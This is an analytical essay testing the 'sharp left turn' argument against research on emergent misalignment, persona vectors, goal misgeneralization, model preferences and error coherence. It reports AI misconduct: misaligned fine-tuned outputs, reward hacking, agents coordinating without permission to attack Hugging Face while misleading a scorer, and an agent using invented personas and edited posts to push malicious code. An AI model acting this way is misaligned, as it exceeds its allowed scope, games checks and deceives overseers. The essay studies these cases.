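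The studies of Claude are a better guide, although developers have since released newer models. These studies suggest that larger models reuse more of their internal machinery. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses the same features across languages more often than a smaller model does. If this trend continues, it will become less accurate to describe models' reasoning as a collection of unrelated tricks, even if they still do simple addition with lookup tables.

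But these studies trace calculations within a single pass or a few lines of text. An AI agent that works for hours also plans in writing, by making notes, reading them back and changing course. No study described here traces such a plan from beginning to end. The notes are easier to read than activations, but a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it described how it added 36 and 59.

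The evidence so far supports one part of premise 1, that training can produce reasoning and planning machinery with many uses. It gives much less support to the idea that a single goal directs this machinery. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line of a poem determines which rhymes the model plans for, and a different prompt would change the target. The maze network has two competing goals, and the Sokoban agent's goal may be inseparable from its method of search. We would expect to see such systems if a planner can take its targets from many sources, as Wentworth's argument about subgoals allows.

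A model could still have a single goal that the workspace method misses, because the method mainly finds concepts that correspond to one word, and the goal might not be such a concept.

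## Experiments that change a model's values and measure its abilities

Researchers can also test whether capability and goals are separable without tracing the calculations inside a network. If the two are separable in operation, it should be possible to change a model's values and leave its abilities intact. If they are entangled, a change in one should spread to the other. (Values here include a model's aims, its restraints and its habits of conduct.)

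These experiments can show whether a model's abilities survive a change in its values, and whether changing its values in one narrow area also changes them elsewhere. Different accounts of a model's internal structure predict different pairs of results.

| What the model contains | Abilities after a change of values | A change of values in one area |
|---|---|---|
| A general planner serving one goal | Survive | Spreads to everything the model does |
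| Many skills, each with its own tendencies | May suffer in that area | Stays in that area |
| Many skills that share one character | Survive | Spreads to everything the model does |

A planner given a new goal would look much like a set of skills given a new character. But the planner's actions should all serve one aim, while a bad character might cause harm that serves no particular aim.

### Training on insecure code

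In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o that they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned the model (trained it briefly again) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

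The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests of this kind, which the original model rarely did. Betley and colleagues also asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user who had had enough of their husband to hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

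The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Betley and colleagues note in the article's supplement that other groups also found more misalignment in larger models. Companies have since released much stronger models, and this trend gives no reason to expect them to be immune.

In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused such requests. Because the same code did not cause misalignment when the user had asked for it, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intention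 the examples imply.

Betley and colleagues got a similar result by fine-tuning on lists of numbers instead of code. A model instructed to be evil had written the lists, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuning data left out that instruction.

The change spreads widely but not evenly. The model trained on numbers was more misaligned when a question had the same format as its training data, and insecure-code models were more misaligned when they had to answer in the form of code. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, gives another example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team fine-tuned a model on recipes that included something poisonous only if they contained fish or seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The misalignment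 stayed within one topic, as the bundle view would predict, but within that topic it spread from cooking to theft.

Adjusting the training schedule does not seem to confine the change in behavior to the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere. Betley and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. It began learning to write insecure code before about step 40, when its other answers became noticeably worse than those of a model trained on secure code. After that, both its tendency to write insecure code and its misalignment grew, so stopping early would not have separated them cleanly.

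### Why a narrow change might spread

According to Evans, fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. There is little text about an assistant that sabotages Python programs but is kind and honest about everything else, and much more about assistants that are malicious in general.

The reasoning resembles weighing two hypotheses. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model gives the generally malicious character a probability of one in a thousand and the narrowly malicious programmer a probability of one in a million. Both would write insecure code, so the examples support them equally, and the general character remains a thousand times more likely no matter how many examples the model sees. Evans admits that this is not a full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

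Another of his team's experiments supports the idea. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify itself as Hitler and to express his political views. The training data contained no politics and no bad behaviour, so the model could not have been generalizing from examples of bad behaviour.

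In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

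They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest is active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

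Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from the text it was first trained on. On their account, fine-tuning on bad examples can strengthen a malicious character because this helps the model predict those examples, but the character also affects the model's answers to everything else. Two other results fit this account. The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for wrong answers, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had learned only to predict text, so the effect does not depend on a developer's safety training.

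Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open-weight models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

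However, a model's values do not all depend on one feature. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal. That description fits a model with a mixture of characters better than a planner that has acquired a new objective.

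The spread can also be reversed. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code. Some of the tendency to write insecure code can therefore remain after the broad misalignment it caused is almost gone.

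Evans is less confident in such repairs. In his team's experiments, corrective fine-tuning made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. A repair may therefore limit the misalignment to fewer situations without removing it.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find a direction that corresponds to a trait. Evans explains to Qureshi that the method compares examples that show the trait with examples that do not. Mini and colleagues made the cheese vector for the maze network in a similar way.

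Suppose a network has only two activations, which average (5, 2) when it flatters the user and (1, 2) when it does not. The flattery vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Subtracting half of this vector from (5, 2) gives (3, 2), which leaves the second activation unchanged and should make the answer less flattering.

According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting persona vectors can change how misaligned a model becomes, during fine-tuning and afterwards. This again suggests that a trait is partly separable from everything else the model does. But Evans cautions that although researchers can use such a vector to control a trait, it doesn't explain the model's whole conception of something like evil.

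Strong steering can also make a model's answers incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength of each feature to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%. A method that replaced a model's values without affecting anything else would not need this limit.

### Whether the abilities survive

The experiments on emergent misalignment are better evidence that a change in values spreads than that abilities survive it. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers before they counted misaligned ones, but under their scoring instructions a completely incorrect answer can get full marks for coherence. The 2026 article reports no scores on general tests of ability.

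Some indirect evidence suggests that much of the ability remains. Wang and colleagues cite another group's 14-billion-parameter models, which gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The quick repairs also suggest that fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o used its knowledge without erasing it, although Wang and colleagues measured its behavior after the repairs, not its knowledge. Evans mentions a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks and then made a reasonably competent attempt to sabotage safety research in a real codebase.

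Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned each of five small open models on mathematics problems, and separately on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers. They then measured accuracy on school mathematics and rated harmfulness from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Model | Accuracy before | After mathematics only | After the mixture | Harmfulness before | After the mixture |
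|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 61% | 60% | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 72% | 73% | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 81% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 36% | 37% | 2.80 | 3.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.74 | 3.08 |

The models learned mathematics about equally well in both cases, even though the mixture left them more harmful than before. Part of the increase in harmfulness may come from further training itself, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. School mathematics is also only one skill, and it hardly depends on values. Skills such as advising a patient or negotiating a contract might suffer more, because doing them well requires attention to what other people want.

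### Whether safety training has its own place in the network

Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the same study differently, concluding that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. They were looking for a part of the network that held only a model's safety training.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weights (a network's parameters) of a base model and its aligned version, and found the directions in which alignment training had changed them most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and split the resulting weight change into a part along those directions and the remainder. For example, if fine-tuning changed the weights by (3, 4) and alignment training had acted only along the first direction, the two parts would be (3, 0) and (0, 4).

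Those directions contributed disproportionately to the effects of both harmful training and mathematics training. If they held only safety, they should contain most of the effect of harmful training and little of the effect of mathematics training. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions preserved 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 19% for random directions. Removing the main directions also failed to separate the two effects, since it reduced accuracy in mathematics along with harmfulness.

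But the scores of some of the larger models suggest that the entanglement is only partial. In Llama 2 7B, the alignment directions preserved 40% of the gain in mathematics, not much more than the 30% that random directions preserved. They preserved 36% of the gain in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. The alignment directions therefore mattered more for harmfulness than for mathematics, though they contributed to both.

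Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the changes made by different kinds of training. The overlap between safety training and harmful training was never the largest, although the two might be expected to act on the same part of the network because they have opposite effects on the same behaviour. When the researchers did the safety training themselves, its directions overlapped most with those of mathematics training. Similarly, the activation patterns that harmful prompts produced often overlapped as much with those of useful prompts as with each other.

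This result and the discovery that one feature can make a model more or less malicious can both be true, because they concern different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared large sets of directions that account for much of the change in a network. A single direction could control a behaviour while making little difference to such a comparison, and the machinery it controls could serve many other purposes. For instance, a model might use the same knowledge of chemistry to answer a student's question, to help a poisoner, or to explain why it won't help one.

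The study is therefore good evidence against a separate compartment for safety, but weaker evidence that changing a model's values must damage its abilities. Even when a network stores two things in the same weights, training can change one with little effect on the other, as the mathematics scores show.

### Reasoning skills and when to use them

Another experiment separates skills from the decision to use them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a "thinking" model that developers had made from it by training it to reason at length before answering. Thinking models are much better at mathematics, and the researchers wanted to know what the extra training had added.

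Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds by what each sentence did. Typical steps include checking a result and going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a pattern that made the base model reason that way when added to its activations.

Venhoff and colleagues then combined the two models into a hybrid, in which the base model wrote the answer while the thinking model ran alongside it. They intervened only when the two models would have chosen different next tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In those cases, they used the thinking model's activations to determine which kind of reasoning was needed, and added the matching pattern to the base model.

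How well this worked depended on how developers had trained the thinking model. Some used reinforcement learning, and others used distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's reasoning. The largest pair of each type, with 32 billion parameters, shows the difference.

| Training | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School mathematics | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
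| Reinforcement learning | Harder mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distillation | School mathematics | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Distillation | Harder mathematics | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the improvement from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. So the claim in their paper's title holds mainly for reinforcement learning. They point out that the low figure for distillation might be due to a weakness in their method of finding the patterns.

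The choice of reasoning step matters. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the patterns with random ones made the hybrid perform worse than the base model.

The hybrid still gets a lot of help from the thinking model, which shows where the base model is about to go wrong. Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few patterns, added at about 5% to 12% of tokens, carry too little information to reveal the answers. That is convincing, but knowing when to stop and check is a large part of being good at mathematics. The tests also covered only mathematics.

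The experiment therefore divides capability into two parts rather than separating it from values. A model that never checks its work will solve fewer problems, whatever its values. Similarly, the surgical patient EVR could reason about his options but could not judge when to stop comparing them.

The result bears on how a general capability core might arise, because if reinforcement learning mostly coordinates existing skills, a model could become much more capable without acquiring a new reasoning faculty. That coordination might eventually become a general planner, or it might remain a set of habits about which kind of step usually comes next. Fine-tuning on insecure code may work similarly, by strengthening a character the model had already learned.

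### Values tied to each other but only loosely to abilities

These experiments suggest that a model's values can be closely tied to each other but only loosely tied to its abilities. Calling values "entangled" can obscure this distinction if it isn't clear what they are entangled with. Emergent misalignment is evidence that values are entangled with each other, but not that a model needs good values to be good at chemistry or programming.

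This is a problem for the simplest version of the bundle. If every skill had its own tendencies, training on bad programming examples should not affect a model's advice about marriage. Defenders of the bundle could say that the tendencies overlap, so that several skills depend on the same character. But then a change in that character could affect many areas at once and leave the skills largely intact.

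These experiments give some support to premise 1 of the sharp left turn argument, which requires that similar abilities could have come with different goals. However, all the fine-tuning experiments began with a model that already had its abilities, so they do not show that training from scratch would have produced the same abilities with any other goal. And if models take their characters from human writing, some combinations of values will be much more likely than others, so not every goal will be equally easy to give a model.

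Entanglement among values could help alignment as well as harm it, because restraints that all depend on one character are more likely to all hold or all fail. If they all failed, a plan like the supplier fraud would be much more likely to go ahead.

Evans expects narrow training in good conduct to spread much as narrow training in bad conduct does. But he thinks the two effects are not equally useful to developers, because a model can be misaligned in many ways, while developers want one specific, detailed form of alignment and want it to be extremely reliable. A generally good character is not enough if a billion people use the model and it behaves very badly in one conversation in a thousand.

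None of these experiments tests premise 4, the claim that a capable system will override restraints because they obstruct its goals. The models learned from bad examples that the researchers chose. To support premise 4, a model would have to override its restraints without such examples, because it had worked out that the restraints obstructed its goals.

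## Whether trained goals and restraints carry over to new situations

An agent can learn the wrong goal without any bad examples, like the maze network that sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

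"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal that training rewarded. The paper describes its experiments as the first to show this failure.

An agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them, so a score alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained with coins at the right end collected about 59% of the coins in the test levels. A baseline agent collected 55.5%, and the small difference might come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking coins.

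An agent with the wrong goal and an agent with no skill can also get equally bad scores. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid, their method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to where its target used to be. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had only memorized one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

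A system can act as though it has a goal without having a general planner. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can happen in a system that has learned no internal search, and that their work does not show such search. Their results therefore support premise 3, that nothing corrects a goal that goes wrong only outside the training cases, but not premise 1.

### What the agents had learned instead

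The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave a high value to being at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and apparently valued the wall that marks the end. If the actor had learned the same thing, it would have stopped at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right, so no single goal explains both its moves and the critic's estimates.

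In another game, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. A planner that wanted to open chests would have noticed that it had enough keys. This agent seems to have learned a habit of collecting keys, which happened to be useful in the training levels.

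Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learns. The goal was not random, even though the reward did not determine it.

The CoinRun agent failed much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere, so the intended goal carried over to places that training had never covered. After the CoinRun agent continued to learn in the test levels without receiving any reward there, it went back for coins it would otherwise have missed.

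But the researchers knew exactly which coincidence had misled the agent, while someone training a language model does not know all the features that happen to accompany good behavior in the training data.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

One way around this is to shape a model's general outlook and hope the model behaves well in situations nobody thought of. OpenAI tested whether stories about AIs could do this in its study of midtraining, a stage between general training on text and final training.

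The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including invented news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI faced a choice and did the right thing. They trained another copy on documents in which the AI did the wrong thing, and a control model on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training. They scored about equally well on tests of science and programming.

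| Test | Similarity to the stories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that the stories grew out of | Very close | The model with good stories did best, the control next, and the model with bad stories worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Close | Same order, smaller differences |
| Chat tests, including deception and blackmail | More distant | The two models with stories did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the control |
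| Agent tests, including secret rule-breaking and impossible programming tasks | Most distant | No significant difference on average |

The stories therefore had little lasting effect on the conduct that matters most. This is consistent with the claim that alignment training carries over less well than skill. But the effects of both the good and the bad stories faded, so the study does not show a general tendency towards misconduct.

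Another result goes against premise 4. In every chat test except blackmail, the models behaved better as their reasoning training went on, although that training rewarded only correct solutions to problems. If better reasoning led a model to discard its restraints, we would expect its behavior to get worse. However, the tests used a fairly small model and gave it few chances to gain anything by breaking a rule.

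On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad stories behaved better than the model trained on good ones. OpenAI cannot explain why bad stories sometimes helped. Reading about alignment failures of any kind may help a model notice them, so that it learns good conduct more easily later. It might also help the model recognize when someone is testing it. The study used only one set of stories at one stage of training, so the effects of other material might last longer.

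By contrast, models trained on insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Those models were trained to write the insecure code themselves, whereas here the model read stories about other AIs. The stories also came before a long period of further training, while the insecure code came last. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

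Premise 4 also requires that a system's actions serve something consistently. Two studies of whether this increases with capability appear to give opposite answers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

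*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

A utility function fits the preferences of larger models better. Their preferences also contain fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

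Mazeika and colleagues also tested corrigibility by describing futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The argument for instrumental incentives predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that strongly prefers saving a life to saving a painting may rate a future with the opposite preference as bad because that preference sounds callous, without having any plan to protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models resist changes to their values. More capable models were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, which one would not expect if capability led them to seek power by any means.

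Models' preferences also became more similar as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping training data. If so, a model's goal is less free to vary than premise 1 suggests, at least among models that learn from the same text. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

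All of this is about what models choose when asked. Their answers might be consistent because they have a consistent picture of what a helpful assistant would say, and that picture might have little influence on what they do during a long task.

### Whether mistakes become more systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at long tasks. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

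error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model writes a program several times, and the code passes a certain check 80% of the time. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is 0.2, and 80% of it is variance, the incoherent part. If the code had failed every time, all the error would be bias.

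Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but when models attempted the same question repeatedly, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

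In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

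Measured incoherence can rise when a model improves, which weakens the result for size. A model that always fails a check has perfectly coherent errors. If a better model passes half the time, its error is smaller but 50% incoherent. Some of the rise in incoherence on hard questions may therefore come from models that used to always fail and now sometimes succeed, which would not show that they are becoming less purposeful.

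The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether models' stated preferences are consistent with one another, and Hägele and colleagues measured whether repeated attempts produce the same result. A more capable model could have more consistent preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes on long tasks.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would weaken the sharp left turn argument, because accidents do not all lead toward the same outcome. But they give two reasons for caution. First, some kinds of error correction reduce incoherence. Averaging four independent attempts, for instance, cuts the variance to a quarter. Second, their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that if a training objective rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come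 to dominate the error as models improve. Both error correction of this kind and a flawed training objective seem to have been present in the most serious incident of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given security flaw in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

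*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

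The trouble began with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason agents joined the attack. Stealing solutions was a less important motive, since many agents had already decided that their task had no solution.

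The agents' instructions allowed only the intended method. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time of the attack soon took part. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious.

### Two explanations of the attack

According to the sharp left turn argument, a general planner would have realized that the rules kept it from its goal and found a way around them. The alternative explanation is that training had rewarded similar conduct, and the agents carried the habit into a new setting.

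OpenAI's investigation gives considerable support to the alternative. Its researchers reviewed the training records and found that the models had learned to get rewards by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it but had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and was also rewarded. Such behaviour became more common over the training runs that led to the internal model.

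In its account of the model's training, OpenAI says that an earlier message board emerged during runs in May and June, although many of the training environments did not allow agents to communicate. OpenAI thinks the agents were generalizing from sessions in which they had a tool for working together. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases rose sharply. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it had also trained the internal model to be "highly persistent and diligent".

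Before July, training had rewarded cheating, exploring beyond the task, cooperating without permission and refusing to give up. This had weakened the systems' restraints, whereas training at the fictional OpenMind in Soares's essay had encouraged its systems to accept restraints.

The agents' attempts at deception also look like products of training. They put great effort into making their records misleading, but almost always to fool the automated scorer, and automated graders had determined their rewards in training. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. A careful planner would have hidden that reasoning, although at least one agent wondered whether anybody recorded it.

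Some of the agents' conduct is harder to explain as habit. Hundreds of them divided up the work, tested each other's results and kept working for days. No training episode OpenAI describes included an attack on an outside company, so the agents must have combined familiar kinds of misconduct into a plan suited to an unfamiliar situation. They also adapted the plan to the results. Activity against Hugging Face fell after about a day, partly because many agents had finished their runs and partly because the attack was producing nothing useful about the scorer. By contrast, the agent in the maze of keys and chests kept collecting keys it did not need.

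The agents' willingness to help each other complicates both explanations. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. An agent that wanted only its own reward would not do this, but one trained to cooperate might. The sacrifice was often small, though, because recruiters looked for agents that had little time left.

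Most plausibly, the agents both had planning skills that worked in a new setting and had acquired, through training, a tendency to use those skills to get past a grader. Their behavior would support premise 4 only if they had overridden their restraints without such training.

OpenAI could test which explanation is right by retraining a model without the episodes in which cheating or unauthorized exploration had earned a reward, then giving it the same impossible tasks. If the misconduct largely disappeared while the model's abilities stayed the same, the habit explanation would be right. If the model rediscovered the misconduct by reasoning about its task, that would be strong evidence for premise 4.

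Researchers could also remove the reason to cheat, for instance by telling agents that nobody will score the result. An agent that cheats out of habit might continue, but one that planned its cheating to raise its score should stop.

The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that trace misconduct to particular training runs. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because it was outside the scope of their agreement with OpenAI, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI itself. Their own findings are also limited. They had six days, and the records for some agents ran to millions of words, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. It made errors, and it was one of the models that had taken part.

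### Restraints that depended on the setting

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software the company uses in its products. The July test used simpler instructions and none of the usual safeguards.

If this preliminary result holds up, it fits the entangled bundle better than a core that overrides whatever is in its way. The model behaved much better in a different setting, even though the task and its abilities were the same. A planner determined to pass the test would have had the same reason to cheat in both settings. A defender of the core could answer that the instructions changed the model's goal to passing within the rules. The model might also have judged that it was more likely to be caught. One could test this second explanation by keeping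 the instructions and credibly telling the model that nobody is watching.

The agents were also more likely to end up on the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Longer reasoning might lead agents to see their restraints as obstacles. Or an agent stuck on an impossible task might just try everything eventually, and a longer run gives it more chances to come across the board.

The message board made the agents' restraints fail together, as in the riskier versions of the supplier fraud example. An agent working separately that found a way to cheat would have affected only its own task, but the board spread each discovery to hundreds of others. Newcomers also seem to have joined in because they saw other agents already taking part.

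Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board. This is not strong evidence of restraint, because most had tasks they could solve and many may never have come across the board.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

A case from the same month gives a better idea of how often restraints held. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a security challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left them with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs.

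| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

92% of the runs had no such actions, compared with 79% for Mythos 5. The 19 actions were not independent, since most belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so a comparison between the models depends on very few events.

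That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

This looks more like premise 4 than anything in the July attack on Hugging Face does. When people obstructed the agent, it deceived them without being told to, and it changed its approach as they responded. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task.

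The habit explanation is still possible, but this case lacks the direct evidence that OpenAI found in its training records. AISI does not say whether Mythos 5's training ever rewarded deceiving people, though Anthropic could check. If it never did, the agent would have had to work out for itself that deception would help, or draw on descriptions of human hackers in its training data, which a security challenge might well lead it to imitate.

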